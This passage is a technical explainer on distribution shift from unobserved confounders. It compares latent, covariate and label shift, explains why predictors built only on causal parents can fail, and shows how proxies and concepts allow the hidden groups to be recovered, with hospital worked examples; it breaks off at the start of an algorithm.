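# Distribution shift in unobserved confounders: why causal predictors fail and what proxies can recover

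## What it means for an unobserved confounder to shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it is later applied to. One possible cause is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. When its values occur at different rates in the new population, the statistical relation between inputs and outcome changes, even though the causal mechanisms stay the same.

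The usual illustration has two hospitals. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) imagine that hospital Q wants to use a model hospital P trained on its own patients. Q has patient records but no outcomes to train on, and its patients differ socially and economically from P's. Suppose the model estimates the risk of diabetes complications from how well a patient's blood sugar is controlled, and neither hospital records income. Low-income patients may find it harder to control their blood sugar, and may also have a higher risk of complications at any given level of control. If Q serves a lower-income district than P, patients with poorly controlled blood sugar will have a higher risk of complications at Q than at P.

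Hospital P is the source domain, which has labelled training data, and hospital Q is the target domain, where labels are missing. The letters p and q denote probabilities in P and Q. X is the set of features, Y is the outcome, and U is the unobserved confounder, here income. Hospital Q needs the target predictor, which is the mean of Y among its patients with features x. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability q(Y = 1 | x).

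### Confounding and causal graphs

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if forcing A to a different value, while holding everything else constant, would change the probabilities of B. If A causes both B and C, and the graph has no other link between them, then B and C are correlated in the data but independent among cases with the same value of A. U confounds X and Y when it has arrows into both, usually alongside an arrow from X to Y. Part of the association between X and Y then comes from U.

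This gives two different answers to the question of how Y depends on X:

p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u)

The first formula gives the distribution of Y among people who have X = x. The second gives the interventional distribution, which is the distribution of Y if someone set X to x for everybody. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) takes this second distribution as the causal effect. Both formulas average the same risks p(y | x, u) over the values of U, but the first weights them by p(u | x) and the second by p(u). Patients with poor control are more likely to have low incomes than patients in general, so p(u | x) puts more weight on low income than p(u) does. We need the first formula to predict the outcome for a patient with poor control, and the second to estimate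 what a change in control would achieve.

### Covariate shift, label shift and latent shift

Without an assumption about how P and Q differ, there is no guarantee that anything learned at P holds at Q. The two standard assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, p(X) changes and p(Y | X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned from younger patients and now has to serve older ones. The usual remedy is to weight each source example by q(X)/p(X) so that the source sample resembles the target. Under label shift, p(Y) changes and p(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than another but causes the same symptoms at both. The remedy is to estimate the ratio q(Y)/p(Y) and use it to rescale the predictions.

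Under latent shift, the distribution of U differs between the domains, p(U) ≠ q(U), while every distribution conditional on U is the same in both, including p(X | U) and p(Y | X, U). In a graph with a domain index E, which labels the population each data point comes from, E's only arrow points to U. Latent shift is also called latent subgroup shift, confounder shift or hidden confounding shift.

The older assumptions of covariate shift and label shift are special cases. In the chain U → X → Y, income would affect complications only through the recorded features. Then p(y | x, u) equals p(y | x) for every u, so p(Y | X) is the same in both domains even if the weights on U change. This is covariate shift. In the chain U → Y → X, the features depend on U only through the outcome, so p(x | y, u) equals p(x | y), and the result is label shift. When U points at both X and Y, neither simplification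 holds. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compares the three graphs and notes that in this third case p(X), p(Y), p(X | Y) and p(Y | X) can all change together. The joint distribution of X and Y given U remains stable, but U is unobserved.

Some invented figures for the diabetes example illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose 20% of patients at P and 60% at Q have low income. At both hospitals, 60% of low-income patients and 20% of the others have poor control. Among patients with poor control, 50% of those with low income and 10% of the others develop complications. Among patients with good control, the rates are 40% and 5%.

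| Quantity | Hospital P | Hospital Q |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20% | 60% |
| Poor control, p(X = 1) | 28% | 44% |
| Complications, p(Y = 1) | 14% | 30% |
| Complications given poor control, p(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | 27% | 43% |
| Poor control given complications, p(X = 1 \| Y = 1) | 54% | 63% |
| Complications if control were set to poor, p(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 18% | 34% |

A covariate-shift correction leaves the predicted risk for a patient with poor control at 27%, when the true risk is 43%, because weights that depend only on X cannot change the risk within a level of X. The label-shift correction does worse. Hospital Q has no outcomes, so the complication rate must be estimated from the share of patients with poor control. The estimate is 66%, when the true rate is 30%, and the predicted risk for the same patient rises to 82%. Even with the true complication rate, the corrected prediction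 would be about 50%. The interventional risk also changes, and it is not the target predictor at either hospital, which suggests that predictors built on causes alone are not safe here.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error that remains after a covariate-shift correction. Before squaring, it is

q(y | x) − p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) [q(u | x) − p(u | x)]

They write that this is zero only when nothing has shifted, which is slightly too strong. It is also zero if the risk does not vary with u at the given x, or if x determines u, because then p(u | x) and q(u | x) agree. They guard against such cases in their simulations by making sure that X determines neither U nor Y. Latent shift therefore does damage to the extent that X leaves U uncertain and U still matters for the outcome once X is known.

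Differences in U can also reverse the apparent direction of a relationship. Reddy and colleagues simulate several populations that differ in the mean of U. Y rises with X within each population, but a linear regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. This is Simpson's paradox, the reversal of a trend when groups are merged. More data from the same populations would make the estimated slope more precise but would not correct its sign.

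### Changed mechanisms and missing groups

Latent shift is a strong assumption because it requires every mechanism to stay fixed. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional case in which it fails. A sepsis model works well at one hospital and badly at another, and reweighting the data does not help. The hospitals use different monitoring devices, which give different readings for the same patient, so p(X | U) has changed and the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. A revised treatment protocol or a new definition of the disease could likewise change p(Y | X, U), the risk for a patient with given features in a given group. For example, the revision of the sepsis criteria from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, which changed which patients count as having sepsis.

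Selection can also look like a shifted confounder. In another of their examples, a specialist hospital admits patients for either severe heart failure or severe asthma. Patients without asthma must have had severe heart failure to be admitted, so asthma looks protective against readmission. The association is weaker at a community hospital with a looser admission policy. If admission depended on U alone, a change of policy would alter only the mix of groups, and the latent shift assumption would still hold. When admission also depends on the recorded conditions, a change of policy alters the distributions within each group and breaks the assumption. Butler and colleagues stress that a changed mechanism, a shifted confounder and selection can all produce the same change in p(Y | X) but call for different solutions. Choosing the right solution requires knowing how the data were generated.

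Whether a change counts as a change in mechanism or a change in U depends partly on what U includes. If U includes the type of monitor as well as the patient's condition, new equipment at Q is a latent shift. Defining U this way helps only if some patients at P were on the same type of monitor.

That condition is positivity, which requires every value of U that occurs in the target to occur in the source as well, so that q(u) > 0 implies p(u) > 0. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, state it as a formal assumption and explain that adaptation to certain shifts is impossible without it. Suppose a group of patients is present at Q but absent at P. Two possible worlds could then agree on all the data from P and all the features at Q, and differ only in how often this group develops complications. No method using those data can tell the two apart, so none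 can find the target predictor for patients who may belong to the group. Groups present at P but absent at Q cause no such problem.

Since U is unobserved, nobody can check positivity by counting the patients in each group. Even when positivity holds, the source may contain too little data. If a group makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, the condition is satisfied, but the model has to learn about half of its future patients from only 1% of the source patients.

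### Proxies, concepts and the data available

Even when latent shift and positivity hold, we cannot tell from X and Y alone which group a patient belongs to. Most of the methods therefore use additional variables.

A proxy, W, is an observed variable that carries noisy information about U. For income, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest the region where a patient lives. In their setting, W must be independent of the other observed variables once U is known, so region can be related to the records and the outcome only through income. This assumption could easily fail, since living far from the nearest clinic might raise the risk of complications at any income.

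A concept, C, is an observed variable through which the whole direct effect of X on Y passes. In a hospital the raw record X might hold temperatures and blood cultures, Y a disease label, and C the physician's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. Within a group, the summary has to contain everything in the record that bears on the outcome: Y is independent of X given U and C. U may still influence the record, the summary and the outcome. (Machine learning also speaks of "concept shift" for a change in p(Y | X); the two uses of the word are unrelated.)

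Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concede that one typically cannot test these independence conditions, because they involve U, and they hope their results will encourage people to collect suitable proxies and concepts by design. The set-up also applies outside medicine. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, describe drones from several manufacturers, where U is manufacturing quality, X the design, Y the flight performance, and W an expert's rough assessment of quality.

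What a method can achieve depends a good deal on which of these variables are available, and where.

| Setting | Labelled source data | Data from the target | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, features only from the target | X, C, W, Y | X | Alabdulmohsin and colleagues |
| One source, proxies and concepts in both domains | X, C, W, Y | X, C, W | Tsai and colleagues |
| Several sources, proxies in all domains | X, W, Y and the domain index E | X, W | Tsai and colleagues |
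| Several sources, target not yet seen | X, Y and E, sometimes W | None | Domain generalisation |

The first three rows are forms of domain adaptation, in which unlabelled target data partly show how the population has changed. In the last row, the model must be trained before any such data exist.

### Where the formulation came from

Statisticians used proxies to estimate causal effects well before anyone used them to adapt predictors. In *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, Kuroki and Pearl (2014) derived conditions under which proxies of an unmeasured confounder are enough to recover a causal effect, with or without an external study of the measurement error. In their general method, they first work out p(W | U), the way the proxy depends on the confounder. Miao and colleagues (2018) showed that two independent proxies that satisfy a rank condition determine the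 causal effect even when p(W | U) remains unknown.

Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues applied these ideas to prediction in a new domain in *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders via Observed Concepts and Proxies*, presented at a 2022 workshop on distribution shift with a result for discrete data. The fuller version, *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (AISTATS 2023), added continuous observations. The quantity of interest was now q(y | x) in a second, unlabeled population, rather than p(y | do(x)) in a single population as in the two older papers. Later methods divide roughly as those older papers do. Some recover the hidden groups and reweight them, while others, beginning with Tsai and colleagues, adapt the predictor without estimating any distribution that involves U.

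## Why predictors built on causal parents lose their guarantee

A common recommendation for prediction under distribution shift is to use only the outcome's direct causes, its parents in the causal graph. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, illustrate the reasoning with an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Once customers learn how the insurer sets premiums, some may choose a different colour and pay less without becoming less likely to claim. Customers who add safety features also pay less, but their risk has fallen. If the insurer ignores colour, customers can lower their premiums only by changing something that affects claims.

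The mathematical guarantee behind this advice depends on whether the data include every common cause of the features and the outcome, and on which part of the system shifts.

### The guarantee with every common cause observed

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, treat each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term. They assume the noise terms are independent, which rules out unobserved common causes. Some of these functions change between domains, but the function that produces Y stays the same. The distribution of Y given its parents is therefore the same in every domain, however much the distribution of the parents shifts. A regression of Y on its parents in the source domain thus estimates the right conditional mean for the target as well.

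This predictor also has a worst-case guarantee. Let S be any set of features for which p(Y | X_S) is the same in every domain, where X_S denotes the features in S, and let f_S be the mean of Y given X_S. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that f_S is minimax, meaning that no predictor, even one that uses every feature, has a smaller worst-case squared error over all target distributions that leave p(Y | X_S) unchanged.

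No predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f_S. The error of f_S depends only on the joint distribution of X_S and Y. For any target distribution, we can construct another with the same joint distribution of X_S and Y, but in which the remaining features are pure noise. The error of f_S is the same in both, and no predictor can beat it in the second, because the extra features carry no information. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case error at least as large as the error of f_S in the original distribution. Since this holds for any target distribution, it holds for the one where f_S does worst.

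The worst-case error depends on the noise. Kühne and colleagues point out that if Y is a function of its parents plus independent noise, the squared error of the causal-parent predictor equals the variance of the noise in every domain. Without that additive form, the best prediction for each case stays the same, but the error can vary because a new domain may contain more cases whose outcomes are hard to predict.

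The theorem has two limits even when there is no hidden confounder. It compares predictors over a class of distributions defined by the set S, so a different stable set is optimal for a different class. It also covers only the worst case, which may be rare. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give an example with an extra feature Z = γY + noise, an effect of the outcome Y whose strength γ differs between domains. If γ averages zero across domains, a pooled regression that includes Z does no better on average in a new domain than a regression on the causes, and usually does worse. If γ has a nonzero average, the regression on the causes is sure to predict better only when γ varies enough, and leaving out Z discards useful information when γ is nearly constant.

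An analyst cannot confirm from source data that the guarantee will hold in the target. With several source domains, the analyst can test whether p(Y | X_S) is the same in all of them, but must assume that it is also the same in the target. Suppose several source hospitals have the same mix of incomes and the same relation between income and blood-sugar control. The risk of complications given control will then be the same at all of them, even though income confounds the two, so the test will not reveal that this risk may differ at a target hospital in a poorer district.

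### The guarantee with a hidden confounder

Part of the guarantee survives hidden confounding, provided the shift leaves the confounder alone. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow an unobserved variable to influence both X and Y. In the notation used here, their model is

Y = f(X) + ξ

where ξ combines the effect of U with independent noise and has mean zero. The causal function f gives the mean of the interventional distribution p(Y | do(x)). Because ξ is correlated with X, f differs from the ordinary regression of Y on X.

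The target domains in their framework arise from interventions on X, or on observed variables that feed into X. For any predictor g, the squared error in a target domain is

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

The middle term is the same in every domain because an intervention on X changes neither U nor the noise in Y. If g = f, the other two terms are zero, so the causal function has the same error, E[ξ²], everywhere. Suppose at least one possible intervention makes X independent of U, as would a programme that set patients' blood-sugar control without regard to income. In that domain the last term is zero for every g, so no predictor can have an error below E[ξ²]. The causal function is therefore minimax.

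Christiansen and colleagues prove a second version for linear predictors. If interventions on X can make it vary without limit in every direction, the causal function f is the only minimax solution. Under milder interventions that preserve the confounding, another predictor may do better. But for any g whose worst-case error is no larger than that of f, the mean of (f(X) − g(X))² is at most 4E[ξ²] in every domain, so g cannot differ very much from f. A predictor can improve on f only by exploiting the correlation between X and ξ, and the fixed variance of ξ limits the possible improvement. A predictor designed for one set of interventions can also do worse than f if the actual intervention lies outside that set.

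A predictor built on causal parents can mean either the regression on the observed causes X or the causal effect of X. These are the same function unless there is hidden confounding. When they differ, only the causal effect keeps the guarantee under shifts in X. The regression loses it because an intervention on X can change how well X predicts the hidden confounder U.

Neither version has a guarantee under latent shift, which changes how the hidden variable arises. Christiansen and colleagues exclude such changes. When the distribution of U changes, E[ξ²] is no longer the same in every domain and ξ may no longer have mean zero, so the step that made f safe no longer holds.

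*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a regression on the observed causes when others are missing from the data.

### The target predictor and the error of the source model

The target predictor follows from the latent shift assumption in two steps. For a yes-or-no outcome,

q(y | x) = Σ_u q(y | x, u) q(u | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) q(u | x)

The first equality is the law of total probability, and the second holds because the risk within each group is the same in both domains. Bayes' rule then relates the group probabilities in the target to those in the source:

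q(u | x) = p(u | x) × [q(u) / p(u)] × [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor does not depend on u and only makes the probabilities sum to one. We can therefore turn the source probabilities into target probabilities by multiplying each group's probability by q(u)/p(u), the factor by which the group has grown or shrunk, and rescaling. If we knew U in the source and could find these ratios, this reweighting would correct the predictor.

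An unadapted source model instead predicts p(y | x), so its error is the same sum over groups that remains after a covariate-shift correction. With only two groups, that sum reduces to a product:

q(y | x) − p(y | x) = [p(y | x, U=1) − p(y | x, U=0)] × [q(U=1 | x) − p(U=1 | x)]

The first bracket is the difference in risk between the groups among cases with the same features. The second is the change in the probability that such a case belongs to group 1. If U has shifted and positivity holds, the second bracket is zero only when x determines the group. So the error at x is zero only if U makes no difference to Y once X is known, or if X determines U.

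With three or more groups, errors can also cancel by coincidence. Suppose the risks at some x are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the group probabilities change from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean risk is 0.3 before and after. A different change in these probabilities would produce an error, so only the two situations above protect the source model against every latent shift.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the error is non-zero whenever both p(X) and p(U) have changed. They infer a non-zero sum from non-zero changes in the group probabilities. But those changes always add up to zero, so they have no effect when the risk is the same in every group.

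Their condition is too demanding in another respect, because a predictor can err even when p(X) does not change. In the main example of Zuo and Wang, the hidden cause is independent of the observed cause, so a shift in the hidden cause changes the outcome at every value of the observed cause but leaves the distribution of the observed cause unchanged. The hidden variable is not a confounder of the observed cause and the outcome, but its shift causes the same error and cannot be detected from the observed cause alone.

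A predictor set to the source causal effect has an error of its own. The difference between the truth in the target and the source interventional value is

q(y | x) − p(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) [q(u) − p(u)] + Σ_u p(y | x, u) [q(u | x) − q(u)]

The first sum comes from the shift in U. The second comes from confounding within the target population, and it would remain even if we updated the causal effect to that population.

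### A binary example

Suppose U = 1 for 10% of cases in the source and 90% in the target. In both domains, X = 1 with probability 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.2 when U = 0. The probability that Y = 1 also depends on X and U in the same way in both domains:

| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X = 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In the source, 26% of cases have X = 1, and 31% of those belong to group 1. The conditional risk in the source at X = 1 is 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.3, or about 0.485. In the target, 74% of cases have X = 1, and 97% of those belong to group 1, which raises the risk to 0.884. The interventional values use the overall group shares as weights, so the source value is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

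| Quantity | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source conditional, p(Y = 1 \| x) | 0.111 | 0.485 |
| Source interventional value, p(Y = 1 \| do(x)) | 0.140 | 0.360 |
| Target predictor, q(Y = 1 \| x) | 0.377 | 0.884 |
| Target interventional value, q(Y = 1 \| do(x)) | 0.460 | 0.840 |

X is the only observed cause of Y here, so the two source rows are the two versions of the causal-parent predictor. At X = 1, the causal effect has an error of 0.524, of which 0.48 comes from the shift in U and 0.044 from confounding in the target. The regression is closer to the truth because it reflects that cases with X = 1 are more likely to belong to group 1, which the shift has made more common.

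Over the whole target population, the target predictor has a mean squared error of 0.137, compared with 0.273 for the source regression and 0.355 for the source causal effect. Both source predictors do worse than always predicting 0.5, which would have an error of 0.25. On source data, the regression and the causal effect have errors of 0.138 and 0.143, so a validation set from the source would not reveal the problem.

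The causal effect sometimes gives the better prediction. If group 1 disappeared from the target, the risk at X = 1 would fall to 0.3, and the causal prediction of 0.36 would be closer than 0.485. The better choice depends on how U shifts, and the source data do not contain that information.

### Why label-shift correction fails too

Label-shift correction relies on p(X | Y) being the same in both domains. Under latent shift this distribution changes by

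q(x | y) − p(x | y) = Σ_u p(x | y, u) [q(u | y) − p(u | y)]

This is the earlier error formula with X and Y exchanged, so it is zero when the features do not depend on U once Y is known, or when Y determines U. (Pure label shift is an exception to the further claim by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that this correction fails under any shift.) Neither condition is likely to hold when U influences X directly. For example, a yes-or-no outcome rarely determines a patient's income.

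In the binary example, the share of cases with X = 1 rises from 61% in the source to 87% in the target among those with Y = 1, and from 17% to 35% among those with Y = 0. An analyst who assumes label shift expects the source shares to hold in the target, and so looks for the mixture of 61% and 17% that gives the target's overall share of 74%. No such mixture exists, and solving the equation anyway gives an outcome rate of 131%.

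We can't count on an error producing an impossible answer that would alert us to it. In the diabetes example, the same calculation gave a plausible but wrong rate. Even with the correct rate of 75% in the binary example, the corrected prediction is close to the truth at X = 1 (0.916) but too high at X = 0 (0.590, when the truth is 0.377).

### A linear example

A linear model shows how large the error can become. Let

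X = dU + noise

Y = bX + aU + noise

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of U. Take a = b = d = 1, and let U and both noise terms have mean zero and variance one in the source. The causal slope is b = 1. Least squares on source data gives a slope of 1.5, because X also carries information about U, and U raises Y.

Now let the distribution of U change, and write t for the mean square of U in the target. It grows if U becomes more variable or if its mean moves away from zero. A predictor with slope 1 leaves the residual U + noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + t. With slope 1.5, half of U cancels, and the error is 1 + (t + 1)/4. With slope 2 the residual is

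Y − 2X = X + U + (noise in Y) − 2X = (noise in Y) − (noise in X)

U cancels, so the error is 2 for any value of t. This predictor in effect uses X both as a cause of Y and as a noisy measurement of U. In general, the slope that cancels U is b + a/d, which exists only if U influences X.

The causal slope beats least squares only if 1 + t is less than 1 + (t + 1)/4, or equivalently if t is below 1/3. Since t = 1 in the source, the confounder must be much less variable in the target. As t grows, the error of the causal slope grows four times as fast as that of least squares, and both errors are unbounded. Only a slope of 2 has a finite worst-case error. Butler and colleagues recommend stable relationships as a baseline that guarantees a minimum level of performance after deployment. The causal effect of X on Y is stable in this example, but a predictor built on it has no such guarantee.

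The best slope for any particular target moves with t. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2024), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive it for linear models with many features and a shifting confounder. With a single feature, and with s for the variance of the noise in X, their formula reduces to

best slope = b + adt / (d²t + s)

In the example with s = 1, this is 1 + t/(1 + t). It equals 1 when U is always zero and 1.5 in the source, and it approaches 2 as t grows. If U and the noise in X are Gaussian with mean zero, this line is also the target predictor, so no nonlinear model would do better. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that weighting the source data by q(X)/p(X) does not solve the problem, as it did not in the diabetes example.

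### The location of the shift

The causal slope is the minimax choice, however, when U keeps its source distribution, with t = 1, and the variance of the noise in X can grow without limit. Its error is 2 for every value of s, because its residual does not contain the noise in X. The error of least squares is 1.25 + s/4 and the error of slope 2 is 1 + s, so both grow without limit. This is consistent with Christiansen and colleagues' theorem for linear predictors.

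| Target domain | Slope 1 (causal) | Slope 1.5 (least squares) | Slope 2 | Best slope for this target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 (error 1.5) |
| Mean square of U rises to 9 | 10 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.9 (error 1.9) |
| Variance of the noise in X rises to 9 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | 1.1 (error 1.9) |

The last two rows are mirror images. For a slope of 1 + k, the mean squared error is

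1 + (1 − k)²t + k²s

The causal slope (k = 0) removes the term in s but is exposed to t, while slope 2 (k = 1) removes the term in t but is exposed to s. If both t and s can grow without limit, every slope has an unbounded worst case. If both have known upper limits, the minimax slope lies between 1 and 2 and is the best slope for a target where t and s both reach those limits. Choosing a robust predictor therefore requires some idea of where the shift will occur and how strong it may be.

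The linear example also shows which condition of the theorem fails. Christiansen and colleagues require X to become unboundedly variable, which it does in both cases because its mean square is t + s. The two cases differ in whether the extra variation comes through U. Their limit of 4E[ξ²] on the distance between the causal predictor and a better one fails for the same reason. The limit is 8 at the source value E[ξ²] = 2, but when t rises to 9, the predictions of slopes 1 and 2 differ by 10 in mean square, and slope 2 has a fifth of the causal slope's error.

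The same trade-off arises in choosing between sets of features. In the main example of Zuo and Wang, Y is the sum of an observed cause, a hidden cause and noise. A third variable, which does not affect Y, equals the hidden cause minus the observed one plus noise, so it is a proxy for the hidden cause. All the causes and noise terms have variance one. Before any shift, a model fitted on only the observed cause has an error of 2, and one that also uses the proxy has an error of 1.5. If the mean of the hidden cause then moves by 4, the errors rise to 18 and 5.5. If noise with a standard deviation of 4 is added to the proxy instead, the first model's error stays at 2 and the second's again rises to 5.5. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations with models trained on several perturbed domains: the proxy helped while its link to the hidden cause was stable, and hurt once that link became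 noisy enough.

Which kind of shift is more common in practice is an empirical question. In the benchmark data that Reddy and colleagues examined, though, models that used all the features were more accurate in new domains than models that used only the causal ones.

Unlabelled target data do not always determine which predictor is best for a particular target. In the last two rows of the table, if U has mean zero and everything is Gaussian, X has the same distribution, with variance 10, but the best slope is 1.9 in one row and 1.1 in the other. An analyst with labelled source data and any number of target values of X could not tell which slope to use. Zuo and Wang similarly prove that no summary of the target's features is enough to choose which features to use when a shift in a hidden cause and a shift in its proxy have the same effect on that summary but favour different feature sets.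 In the Gaussian example, the latent shift assumption would rule out the extra noise in X, so the slope to use would be 1.9.

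## Recovering the hidden groups and reweighting them

A latent shift is easiest to correct when U is missing only from the target data. For instance, a hospital may collect a sensitive demographic category while training a model but have no access to that category once the model is in use. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues start from this case because the same correction works for a hidden U once the analyst has recovered the groups.

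### When the source data include the groups

Averaging the group risks with group probabilities reweighted by q(u)/p(u), as in section 2, gives the reweighting formula:

q(y | x) ∝ Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x) q(u)/p(u)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for each outcome y and divide each result by their sum. The source data supply p(y | x, u) and p(u | x), but not the ratios q(u)/p(u).

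Unlabelled target features supply these ratios. The group probabilities at any x must sum to one in the target, which implies

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_u p(u | x) q(u)/p(u)

The left-hand side compares how often x occurs in the two populations. There is one linear equation for each value of x and one unknown ratio for each group.

In the binary example, X = 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 in both domains, and for 74% of all cases in the target. With two groups, the system reduces to one equation for the target share of group 1, written s:

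0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.74

The solution is s = 0.9. Group 1 made up 10% of the source, so its weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the weight of group 0 is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. At X = 1, the source probabilities are 0.308 for group 1 and 0.692 for group 0. Multiplying by the weights gives 2.77 and 0.077, which rescale to 0.973 and 0.027. The predicted risk is then 0.973 × 0.9 + 0.027 × 0.3 = 0.884, which is the true value.

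The equations determine the ratios only if the groups differ in their features. Suppose X = 1 for 52% of group 1 and 48% of group 0. To find s, we would then divide by 0.04 instead of 0.6, which would multiply any sampling error in the target share of X = 1 by 25. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of s is about 0.02 in the original example and about 0.4 in this variant. A two-valued X also gives only two equations, so it cannot determine the ratios for three groups.

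When X has many features, an analyst can replace it in these equations with any function of X, such as the group that a classifier predicts. The equations then need only the rates at which the classifier confuses one group with another. This is black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018 for label shift. It works here because U plays the same role under latent shift as Y does under label shift.

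Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a new target requires new ratios but no retraining. However, the accuracy of the group risks depends on the source data used to estimate them. In the binary example, only 200 of 10,000 source patients belong to group 1 and have X = 0, while such patients make up 18% of the target.

### What the concept and the proxy contribute

If the source data lack U too, the analyst has to infer the groups from the way the observed variables depend on one another. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do this with the concept C and the proxy W. Among patients in the same group with the same value of C, the variables X, W and Y are independent. Their joint distribution at a given c is therefore a mixture with one term for each group:

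p(x, w, y | c) = Σ_u p(u | c) p(x | c, u) p(w | u) p(y | c, u)

Each term is a product, so any association among X, W and Y at a given c must come from differences between the groups.

The concept C makes this possible. If X affected Y other than through C, X and Y would remain associated within a group, and an analyst could not separate that association from the effect of U.

The proxy is needed because many different divisions into groups fit X and Y alone, and many fit X and W alone. Suppose that in the binary example W = 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Then W = 1 for 38.5% of source patients with X = 1 and 21.6% of those with X = 0. The same two percentages would result if W = 1 for 90% of group 1 instead of 80% and group 1 were slightly smaller. With three variables that are independent within each group, only one division fits, provided some rank conditions hold.

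Kuroki and Pearl used a version of this argument to find the causal effect of C on Y. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that it also determines p(W | U), and from there every other distribution that involves U.

### Two matrices and their eigenvectors

The calculation compares two matrices, A and B. The entries of A are probabilities of X and W at a fixed value of C, and B has the same layout but counts only cases with a fixed outcome y. When X and W have two values each, the matrices are

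A = [ 1, p(W=1 | c) ; p(X=1 | c), p(X=1, W=1 | c) ]

B = [ p(y | c), p(y, W=1 | c) ; p(y, X=1 | c), p(y, X=1, W=1 | c) ]

where a semicolon separates the rows.

To continue the binary example, we need a concept. Let C be a two-valued summary that agrees with X for 90% of patients in each group. The following risks by concept and group reproduce the earlier risks by feature and group exactly:

| p(Y = 1 \| c, u) | U = 0 | U = 1 |
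|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| C = 1 | 0.325 | 0.95 |

Among 100,000 source patients, those with C = 1 then divide as follows:

| Patients with C = 1 | Any W | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome, any X | 30,800 | 10,600 |
| Any outcome, X = 1 | 23,400 | 9,000 |
| Y = 1, any X | 14,635 | 7,145 |
| Y = 1, X = 1 | 12,105 | 6,525 |

Dividing the upper two rows by 30,800 gives A, and dividing the lower two by 30,800 gives B. Every number in the table comes from observed variables.

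The mixture formula implies that both matrices are products of the same hidden pieces:

A = RᵀMS

B = RᵀMΛS

S has one row for each group, containing 1 and p(W=1 | u), and R has the same form with p(X=1 | c, u). M is a diagonal matrix of the group shares p(u | c), and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the group risks p(y | c, u). B differs from A only by the factor Λ. If we multiply B by the inverse of A, R and M cancel:

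A⁻¹B = S⁻¹ΛS

This is an eigendecomposition of A⁻¹B. The eigenvalues are the risks in the hidden groups, and the rows of S are the left eigenvectors, which are row vectors that the matrix only rescales. An eigenvector can have any length, but the first entry in each row of S must be 1, which fixes the scale.

The counts in the table give

A⁻¹B = [ 0.117, −0.167 ; 1.042, 1.158 ]

with eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.325, which are the risks in the two groups at C = 1. Multiplying the row vector (1, w) by this matrix gives a first entry of 0.117 + 1.042w, and this must equal the eigenvalue. For the eigenvalue 0.95 the solution is w = 0.8, and for 0.325 it is w = 0.2. We have recovered the proxy's distribution in each group without observing the groups.

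Alabdulmohsin and colleagues list the assumptions this step requires when all variables are discrete. X and W must each have at least as many values as there are groups, and their distributions must vary enough between groups for the matrices to have full rank. The groups must also have different risks at the chosen c, because equal eigenvalues would leave their eigenvectors undetermined. The analyst must also choose the number of groups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest using the number of values of W or, if there is reason to think there are fewer groups, dropping categories of W until the numbers match.

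With real data, A must also be far enough from singular for its inverse to be reliable. For two groups, the determinant of A is the covariance of X and W at the chosen c, which equals

p(U=0 | c) p(U=1 | c) × [difference between groups in p(X=1 | c, u)] × [difference between groups in p(W=1 | u)]

This covariance is 0.031 in the example. A sample of 10,000 source patients would contain about 3,080 with C = 1, and the standard error of the covariance would be about 0.004. If W = 1 for 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, the covariance would fall to 0.005, not much more than its standard error. The identification theorem would still hold, but the estimate of A⁻¹B would be close to noise.

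### From the proxy to a prediction

Algorithm 1 of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues has six steps. With the numbers of the binary example, they are:

1. Form A and B from the source data for a chosen c and y.
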